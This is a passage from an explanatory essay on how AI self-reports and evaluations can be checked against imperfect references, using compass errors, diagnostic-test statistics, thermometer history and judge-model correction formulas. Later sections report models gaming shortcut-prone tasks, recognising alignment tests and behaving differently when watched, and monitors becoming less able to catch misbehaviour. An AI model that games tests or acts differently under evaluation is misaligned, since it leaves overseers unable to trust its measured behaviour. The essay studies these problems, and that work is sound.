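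The flight recorder alone could not have revealed the error either, because it took its heading from the same gyro as the captain's display and so recorded the same error. The investigators compared the recorded heading with the aircraft's radar track. Wind can make an aircraft's track differ from its heading in flight, but on the runway the two should match. During the take-off and landing rolls, the radar track matched the published runway heading, while the recorded heading was about 50° off. The difference stayed between 49° and 53° throughout the flight, so almost all of the error was there from the start and drift changed it by only a few degrees.

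The reference was bad in London and the gyros followed it, whereas the problem in Brisbane was a gyro that didn't follow a good reference. *TM 55-1510-221-10*, a US Army aircraft manual, has much the same rule for polar regions as the Air Force. Crews run the gyro free there and enter latitude corrections by hand, but they run it slaved wherever magnetic references are reliable. The rule works because a crew knows roughly where the aircraft is without checking the gyro or the compass. It would not have helped at London City, where the airport published no warning about the holding area until January 2007.

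### What disagreement and agreement show

If two headings differ by 60°, at least one must be wrong by 30° or more, but the difference doesn't show which one. Which is more likely to be wrong depends partly on how often each source is wrong. Even an accurate reference can be the more likely one to be wrong when the errors it is used to detect are rare.

In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) estimate that about 1% of a herd of 118 cattle in north-east England, where tuberculosis is uncommon, is infected. A blood test detects 91% of infected animals and correctly clears 96.5% of healthy ones. An animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of having tuberculosis, because there are so many healthy cattle that the test wrongly flags more of them than it detects infected ones. Likewise, if an AI agent rarely makes false claims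 about its work, most of the claims that a fairly accurate checker rejects may be true.

Instruments can also agree with each other and all be wrong. The AAIB quotes a pilot who lined up at New York's La Guardia Airport on a runway with a heading of 310° and saw 350° on the display. The captain's display and two other indicators showed the same wrong heading, and no warning flags appeared. A magnetic anomaly at the gate where the aircraft had been parked had affected all four, and the aircraft had reached the runway in under four minutes, too soon for the system to recover.

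A third source helps only if its errors are independent of the others', meaning that, whatever the right answer is, one source being wrong doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If one source copies another, as the Brisbane recorder copied the captain's display, the majority always matches those two and is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single source.

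Two sources can also make the same errors when neither copies the other. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that severe cases of a disease are often easier to detect. Quite different tests may therefore miss the same mild cases. Likewise, two people marking a model's answers may make the same mistakes on the hardest questions, even when working separately.

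### Two imperfect tests and no perfect one

Doctors often have to judge a new test against an old one that makes mistakes. If they treat the old test as perfect, they count its mistakes against the new one. Keddie and colleagues simulated a disease that half the population has and a culture test that misses 35% of infections. With those figures, about a quarter of the people with negative cultures are infected. A blood test that correctly gives a negative result for 90% of healthy people would appear to do so for only about 76%, because each infection it detected and the culture missed would count as a false alarm.

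*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) cites an early study of computer diagnosis that treated the physician's diagnosis as correct, which inflated the computer's apparent errors.

Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests can sometimes be used to estimate each other's error rates. In their method, everyone in two populations takes both tests, and one population has more disease than the other. There are six unknowns: the share of people with the disease in each population, and each test's false positive and false negative rates.

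In each population, a person can test positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so three of them are free to vary. Two populations therefore supply six free values, exactly as many as there are unknowns. For example, if θ is the share of people with the disease, α₁ and α₂ are the false positive rates, and β₁ and β₂ are the false negative rates, then

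share positive on both tests = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

The first term covers sick people who test positive on both tests, and the second covers healthy people who wrongly test positive on both. Similar equations give the other shares, and solving all six equations together gives the unknowns.

This works only under three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, because otherwise the second population repeats the values from the first. According to Lewis and Torgerson, the method can perform very poorly even when the two rates are just similar. Each test must also have the same error rates in both populations, although they stress that a test's accuracy depends on who is tested. Finally, the two tests' errors must be independent, because the equation multiplies the error rates together.

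Even then, two solutions fit the data equally well. In one of them, the sick and the healthy are swapped and both tests are nearly always wrong. Researchers have to rule that one out by assuming that the tests are better than chance, which they cannot establish from the data.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates are close to the miss rates among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, which were 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the Tine test.

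That is a good result for tests that might well share errors, since both were skin tests. The paper's example of tests with unrelated bases is an X-ray and a blood test. The comparison with confirmed patients also covers only missed cases, so it can't show whether the two tests gave false positives for the same healthy people.

### How shared errors mislead the method

A made-up case with two markers shows what happens when errors are not independent. Suppose a model gets 80% of one set of questions right and 40% of a harder set, and each marker misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If the markers' errors are independent, two markers with the same error rate e should disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of answers. Here that is 18% in both sets, which correctly implies an error rate of 10%.

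Now suppose the markers make some of their mistakes on the same answers. Each still misjudges 10%, but they disagree less often. The table shows what the Hui-Walter method would estimate.

| Answers both markers misjudge | Answers they disagree on | Estimated error rate of each marker (true rate 10%) | Estimated accuracy on the easier set (true figure 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 10.0% | 80% |
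| 3% | 14% | 7.6% | 78% |
| 6% | 8% | 4.2% | 76% |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The method treats shared mistakes as the truth. Two markers who always make the same mistakes appear perfect, which is a risk when one AI model marks another that learned from much the same text. Six values are just enough to find six unknowns, so the equations fit the data exactly in every row and leave no spare data that could reveal the problem.

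Real data show larger errors of the same kind. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) compares several such estimates with the truth. In one case, 666 people took three hearing tests. A related method, which uses three tests on one population and also assumes independence, estimated the first test's false positive rate at 12.9%, while a proper examination found it was 40.1%. The method also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%.

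In Spencer's second example, researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about low grades, such as whether they had ever received a D or an F. Using only the answers, the method estimated that 2.1% of those with such a grade had denied it when asked the first question. University records showed that 26.2% had. People who have forgotten a bad grade, or prefer to hide it, are likely to deny it however the question is worded, so their consistent answers look accurate.

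Asking an AI system one question in several ways has the same weakness. This may be why agreement among a model's own answers was such a poor reference for its confidence in the tests by Hedna and colleagues.

These methods tend to make tests look more accurate than they are. Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains that they in effect select whichever version of the truth makes the tests look most accurate. If the tests are better than chance and a few other conditions hold, the true error rates can't be lower than the estimates, apart from sampling error, so the estimates are still useful as minimums. For example, if two markers appear to be wrong 8% of the time, they are probably wrong at least that often.

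Some estimates of a reference's error rate are too uncertain to be useful. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the Hui-Walter method to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, comparing juries' verdicts with those the judges would have given. They estimated that a judge had zero chance of convicting an innocent defendant, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. Spencer analyzed 271 later trials with a different model and estimated the chance of convicting an innocent defendant at 37% for judges and 25% for juries. Judges and juries hear the same evidence, so a convincing but mistaken witness can mislead both.

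Researchers can add terms for shared errors to the equations, but each term adds an unknown, and Lewis and Torgerson note that each unknown requires another data value from more tests or populations. Keddie and colleagues recommend including these terms even when researchers are unsure whether errors are shared, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they simulated five tests and knew that one was independent of the other four. A team with several AI markers would also need to know which, if any, it could treat as independent.

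### How anyone came to trust a thermometer

A compass swing works because the mechanic has a better reference, and someone must have checked that reference against another. At the start of such a chain, there is no better reference to check against. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describe how scientists overcame this problem with thermometers.

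To put numbers on a thermometer, its maker needs a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature. But the obvious way to check whether the temperature stays the same is with a thermometer. Seventeenth-century makers tried melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest days of summer as fixed points. Boiling water seemed better, but its temperature turned out to vary too. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.0°C in a metal vessel and 101.2°C in a glass one. Jean-André De Luc had earlier spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then did not boil until it reached 112°C.

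The temperature of steam turned out to be steadier. In 1842 François Marcet showed that when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that dust-free steam could cool below its usual condensation point without condensing. Earlier scientists had got steady readings partly by luck, because ordinary air is dusty and they did not know that the dust mattered.

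By Chang's account, scientists began with the human sense of hot and cold, which is good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube rises as it gets warmer. Such a tube without a scale, called a thermoscope, can then correct the sense that first gave people reason to trust it. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into lukewarm water, the water feels different to each hand, but the thermoscope gives the same reading beside both. The new standard only has to agree with the old one in most cases. Scientists then used thermoscopes to look for fixed points, and fixed points to make thermometers with numbers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

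Makers set mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to agree at two fixed points, 0° and 100°, so their agreement there didn't show that any of them was accurate at other temperatures. When the mercury thermometer read 50°, the alcohol one read 44° and the water one 26°, according to NYU. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by comparing those of the same kind with each other. If two mercury thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. But a kind of thermometer can pass this test and still be wrong. Regnault's comparisons favoured air thermometers without establishing that air expands evenly, and they went up to only about 340°C.

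For hotter things, such as kilns, the potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured temperature by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, including how long an object took to cool and how much air expanded. Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other", as quoted by NYU. That agreement deserves some weight, because methods this different are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

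Chang offers this as an account of how knowledge improves, and does not claim that agreement among standards proves them right. Standards that repeatedly correct each other can also end up sharing an error, just as a gyro reset to a biased compass takes on its error. Thermometer makers avoided this partly by bringing in new evidence from sources such as steam, air and cooling times. Two AI models that only corrected each other's answers would have no such outside evidence.

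### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that evidence alone can always show whether an instrument works. His best-known example, in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, is the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To know whose detectors worked, they had to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect, but they could find that out only with a working detector.

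Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that physicists ended the dispute partly by judging one another's skill and credibility, because the measurements alone could not settle it.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good evidence. They fed artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could detect the pulses. Their method of analysis also found such pulses better than Weber's did. Weber also reported that his detector and another laboratory's had recorded signals at the same moments, but he had misread the time zone, and the recordings were about four hours apart. No wave could have caused those matches, so his analysis was evidently finding matches that weren't real.

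Collins answered that artificial pulses are a fair test only if real waves resemble them, and the two sides disagreed partly about whether they do. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the four-hour mistake. When physicists first detected gravitational waves, in 2015, they used two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, so that a passing lorry or a local tremor was unlikely to disturb both at once.

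Both of Franklin's examples suggest ways to test a reference for AI self-reports. A team can insert answers it knows are wrong and count how many the marker passes, much as Weber's critics used artificial pulses. It can also pair each answer with the wrong question, much as Weber accidentally mismatched his recordings, and see whether the marker still passes it. Collins's objection applies to the first test, since the mistakes people plant may be easier to spot than those a model makes itself.

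## How accurate are the references used to check AI answers?

Planted mistakes can show how often a marker goes wrong, but some references depend on a marker much less than others. People check AI answers against machine-checked proofs, executed tests, later outcomes, expert labels and judge models. The list starts with references that rest almost entirely on logic or physical fact and ends with those that rest on opinion. It isn't a strict ranking of accuracy, because each kind has a known way of going wrong.

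### From proofs to judge models

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but that statement may not match the question someone asked. For example, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean's mathematical library, because division has to return some value. If a problem asks for a number whose reciprocal is zero, Lean will accept zero as an answer, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. So someone still has to read the statement to check that it matches the question, but they don't have to read the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

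Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, but not whether the tests measure what the user wanted. OpenAI, in guidance on outside evaluations, warns of shortcuts in a task or its scorer that earn a model credit for something it hasn't done. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), gives an example from a task with known flaws. Claude Fable 5.2 tailored its optimisations to the cases in the test and did an unusual amount of the work outside the function that the test measured, so the measurement was accurate but covered only part of the work.

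A software check can also fail when nothing is exploiting it. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, local businesses and toys, then checked whether each recommended title existed in the catalogue. A common text-matching rule accepts any title that contains all the words of some catalogue entry, so one badly shortened entry can match hundreds of titles. The rule matched 93.8% of a sample of recommended toys when run over the whole toy catalogue, whereas a human annotator found 48.9%.

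When AI predictions are checked against later outcomes, such as clicks or loan defaults, nobody has to grade them, but people's responses to a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients have the complication, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by 20 percentage points. Lenders have a different problem because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

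Most answer keys are expert labels, and audits have found many errors in them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key or unclear wording. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

Harder tests may have less accurate answer keys, because fewer people can check the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The test's makers later put the rate of expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%. A team that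 reset the model's confidence to match that score would make a perfect model underconfident.

Human labels can also pick up errors from the instrument they are supposed to check. In Ravikumar's first round of labelling, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries that the matching method under test had retrieved. Whenever the method missed an entry, the annotator missed it too, so in the catalogue where the method made the most mistakes, it appeared to find every real title. Ravikumar discarded those labels. The form for the second round still displayed the judge model's verdict, which may have swayed the annotator. A repeat of 59 items with the verdict hidden agreed with the original labels 94.9% of the time, but the repeat also changed some of the entries on display, so it could not rule out that the verdict had influenced the labels.

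Judge models are cheap and can mark almost anything, including essays and advice that have no answer key. They have known biases, such as favouring an answer for its length or position. They may also make the same mistakes as the model they mark, and a model trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Even so, a judge model was the most accurate method overall in Ravikumar's study. Its count of real titles was 4 points below the annotator's, while the text-matching rule's count, given the same candidate entries, was 14 points above.

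### Correcting a judge of known accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a judge marks answers right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the answers that the judge passes consist of some right ones and some wrong ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

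Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to use the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models.

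Suppose a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 marks a model that is right half the time. The judge passes 67.5% of all answers, made up of 47.5% that are right and 20% that are wrong. If the model had stated 50% confidence, it was perfectly calibrated, and resetting its confidence to the judge's figure would introduce an error of 17.5 points. The formula recovers the model's true accuracy, since (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275 ÷ 0.55 = 0.50.

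The size of the error depends on the model's accuracy, much as a compass's deviation depends on heading.

| True accuracy | Rate the judge reports | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | +40.0 |
| 25% | 53.8% | +28.8 |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 |
| 75% | 81.3% | +6.3 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

A team that tested this judge on easy questions, where the model is right 90% of the time, would see almost no bias and might then trust the judge on hard questions, where the bias is large. The judge also understates progress, because a real improvement of 10 points raises measured accuracy by only 5.5.

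Like recalibration, the correction doesn't show which answers are wrong. When the model is right half the time, about three in ten of the answers the judge passes are wrong (20 of every 67.5).

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. Its marks carry no information, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, a small error in either number greatly changes the result.

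### How many human marks does the correction need?

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. To estimate them, people have to mark some of the answers that the judge has marked. Lee and colleagues give the uncertainty that results. If the judge passes a share p of n answers, and people have measured its sensitivity q₁ on m₁ right answers and its specificity q₀ on m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

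[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

A team can cheaply shrink the first term by having the judge mark more answers, but shrinking the other two requires more human marks.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human marks are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points. The judge in this example passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, which implies that the model gets nothing right. This makes the case favourable, because accuracy cannot be negative and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, an interval that narrow would take about 540 human marks by the variance formula.

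A weak judge may not be worth using. Suppose people mark a random sample of 200 answers, the lenient judge marks 10,000, and the model is right half the time. The table compares five ways of estimating the model's accuracy.

| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's marks, uncorrected | 17.5 points too high | 0.5 points |
| The Rogan-Gladen correction | Very small | 4.9 points |
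| The 200 human marks alone | None | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | None | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | Very small | 2.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human marks. Prediction-powered inference does a little better. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average gap between the judge and the humans on the small set. The judge would pass about 135 of the 200 and the humans 100, so the method subtracts 17.5 percentage points.

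The tuned version instead starts from the human average and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large and small sets. The best fraction here is about 0.61. It plays the same role as the gain K in the Kalman filter, because it falls as the judge becomes less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also shows that the tuned version does as well as any method can without further assumptions. But even the best method gains little precision from a poor judge. The combined data give a standard error of 2.9 points, about the same as 300 human marks would give on their own, so the lenient judge's 10,000 marks add about as much precision as 100 human marks. If the judge's specificity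 were 0.95 instead of 0.60, the combined data would be as precise as about 970 human marks.

Choosing which answers people mark can also help. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then mark more of whichever type adds more uncertainty. For the lenient judge, marking 138 wrong answers and 62 right ones cuts the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen correction from 4.9 points to 4.6. This requires a way to find wrong answers before anyone has marked them.

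A reference can also combine many judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges on four sets of paired answers. Li then used the known correct choices in half of each set to turn the votes into probabilities. Keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. On the set with 174 judges, the improvement was equivalent to giving the correct choice a probability of about 99.4% instead of 98.7%.

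Weak judges can add information if someone has measured the pattern in their errors. When there are only two choices, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because a team can reverse the weaker judge's votes. Li's proof of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. The full panel kept its advantage when Li removed judges from the same model family, but the remaining judges may still not be independent.

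### When the judge's errors change with the subject

Each of these methods measures the judge on one set of answers and applies the result to another. If the two sets differ, the effect depends on the method.

Suppose a team measures the lenient judge on questions the model gets right half the time, then uses it on easier questions the model gets right 75% of the time. The judge passes 81.3% of the new answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 17.5-point gap measured on the first set and arrives at 64%, which is 11 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 75%, because it depends only on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which have not changed.

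That is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction despite its larger variance. Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference because they assume that the human-marked answers are a random sample of all the answers. The two papers don't really conflict. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a team that can draw a fresh random sample from current use, while Rogan-Gladen is safer for one that has to reuse old human marks.

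Neither method works if the judge becomes less accurate. If its specificity falls to 0.40 on a harder subject, the judge passes 77.5% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. A Rogan-Gladen correction based on the judge's earlier error rates lowers that to 68%, still 18 percentage points too high.

Ravikumar's study suggests that such changes can be large. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given eight catalogue entries for each recommended title and had to identify which, if any, was the same item. The annotator's 201 labels show how often the judge was wrong in each catalogue.

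| Catalogue | Judge's error rate | Real titles it rejected | Invented titles it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.023 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 3 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 0.075 | 6 of 52 | 0 of 28 |
| Amazon (toys) | 0.218 | 9 of 37 | 8 of 41 |

The judge was wrong more than nine times as often on toys as on films, with the same instructions and kind of question. A correction based on one catalogue's error rates can give impossible results in another. By the judge's count, 11.6% of the businesses Mistral Large recommended were not in the Yelp catalogue. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the toy catalogue would give −23%.

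Correcting each subject separately requires enough labels for each one. On MovieLens, where the sample included only three invented titles, the correction gave three of the four models a negative rate of invention. The sampling may have contributed, because Ravikumar selected titles partly by whether the system had judged them to be in the catalogue. This over-represents rejected titles and so exaggerates how often the system rejects real ones. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

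On toys, the judge rejected nine real titles and accepted eight invented ones. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so the share of titles it marked as real was only 1.3 percentage points too low, even though more than a fifth of its individual marks were wrong. A judge's overall agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to the rate it will report. By one standard measure of agreement, a rule that accepted every title scored about as well as some of the actual matching methods.

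The judge's errors matter less when the error in the self-report is large. On toys, the four models' stated confidence was between 24 and 43 points higher than the share of their titles that existed, and no plausible mistake by the judge would make them well calibrated. On Yelp, Mistral Large seemed slightly underconfident, but the gap was too small to count as underconfidence under one of three alternative ways of matching titles.

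### When the model recognises the test

A pilot can rely on the compass only in steady flight. Tests of AI systems are also reliable only under some conditions, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Recent models often recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that test awareness had shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewer found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for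 Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, neither percentage shows how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A better way is to change what the model is told and compare the results. peralice did this with a task designed to encourage models to take a shortcut. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

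A larger comparison at OpenAI had a different result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the purpose of the test did. The effect of a correct stated purpose was opposite to that of an incorrect one.

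The wording of peralice's sentence may reconcile the two results. By mentioning agent behaviour, it revealed both that there was a test and what the test was for. Research on an older model, Qwen3-32B, also suggests that the purpose a model assumes matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions rather than a test of its limits.

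Test results can therefore be too favourable or too harsh. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A team can't correct for test awareness with a standard figure, as a pilot can with a compass correction card, because the size and direction of the error depend on each model's guess about the test's purpose.

This uncertainty affects judgements about serious risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively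 agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's tests and safeguards had shown that the models were safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says the company made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave test awareness as its main reason for doubting the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment.

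Low sensitivity makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an assessment wrongly raises the alarm about 5% of safe models. If the assessment detects 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.2%. If dangerous models recognise the assessment often enough that it detects only half of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.5%.

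The compass comparison does not fully fit a model that recognises a test. A compass in a turn gives a wrong reading of the aircraft's heading, whereas the test may accurately record the model's behaviour, but that behaviour may differ from what the model does when it isn't being tested. An aircraft would have the same problem if it changed direction whenever the pilot looked at the compass.

With peralice's added sentence, a perfect marker would correctly find that Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time. A team that used that figure for the same task without the sentence would be off by 27 percentage points. The correction formula wouldn't help, because the marker's sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and a larger sample would only make the 7% more precise. Pilots know when they are turning, but a team may not know when a model has recognised a test, because the model can do so without writing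 anything that shows it.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, such as making tests resemble real use, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The Qwen3-32B results suggest that test awareness takes more than one form, which would complicate suppression. Removing a model's belief that a test concerns its abilities could change its behaviour differently from removing a belief that it concerns safety.

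Teams can avoid part of the problem by checking a random sample of real use. For example, they could compare what an agent told users about its work with the logs of those tasks. A small sample will probably miss rare and serious misbehaviour, so developers also use monitors, often judge models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. These monitors are also becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent misbehaving. They found that many of these properties were weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected.

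## What can a report about a model's internal state be checked against?

If monitors can rely less on what a model writes while it works, a team might ask the model what it believes or wants. The reply is another self-report, but the team has no answer key or log to check it against. Researchers have no agreed instrument for measuring what a model "believes" or "prefers", and they disagree about what such an instrument would have to measure.

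Researchers have tried three substitutes for a compass when checking a model's report about its internal state. They can compare the report with what the model does later. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a state from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Or they can put a state into the model themselves and see whether it reports the change. An injected state is like a surveyed heading in a compass swing, because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance.

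### Injecting a known state

Concept injection starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave Claude models prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded their activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector specific to bread.

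Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one on this trial. While the model read the question and wrote its reply, Lindsey added the pattern at one layer, meaning one of the network's successive stages of computation:

altered activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

The text of the prompt stayed the same, so the model could not get the word from it. A judge model counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Control trials with no injection measured false alarms.

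Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. Injection tests the first two, accuracy and causal grounding, because the experimenter changes the model's internal state and can see whether the report changes to match.

Internality means the state must influence the report through the network, not through text the model has already written. If "bread" is injected, the model might report the injection after three sentences because its text keeps mentioning bread, but any reader of that text could do the same. The report therefore has to come before the model first writes the injected word.

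The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter makes a model more likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the likeliest word to finish the sentence. To meet the criterion, it must register that it has a thought about love before it says so. Lindsey did not directly find such a representation. The yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself turn a "no" into a "yes". Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers.

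Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

With rates like these, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and count every failure to detect one as a denial. After a denial, the chance that there was an injection is still 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8), only slightly below the initial 50%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but even at 3%, a "yes" would be right 87% of the time.

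That figure depends on injections being common. If only one conversation in 100 contained a state worth reporting, and the false-alarm rate were 3%, 6% of the "yes" answers would be right.

The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the answer was yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

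### Results from other models

The newest Claude model in Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1, is several versions older than Fable 5.2. Most of the later evidence comes from open models, whose activations anyone can alter. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3 235B. Three versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to be conservative, produced no false alarms in either model.

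They also compared three versions of Gemma. The base model had learned only to continue text, and the released version had further training as an assistant. In the third, the researchers removed the pattern of activity that leads the model to refuse requests, because they suspected this pattern also made the model deny having thoughts. The last column of the table assumes that half the trials contain an injection.

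| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injections noticed | False alarms | Chance that a denial is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42% | 51% |
| Released model | 10.8% | 0% | 47% |
| Released model, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 28% |

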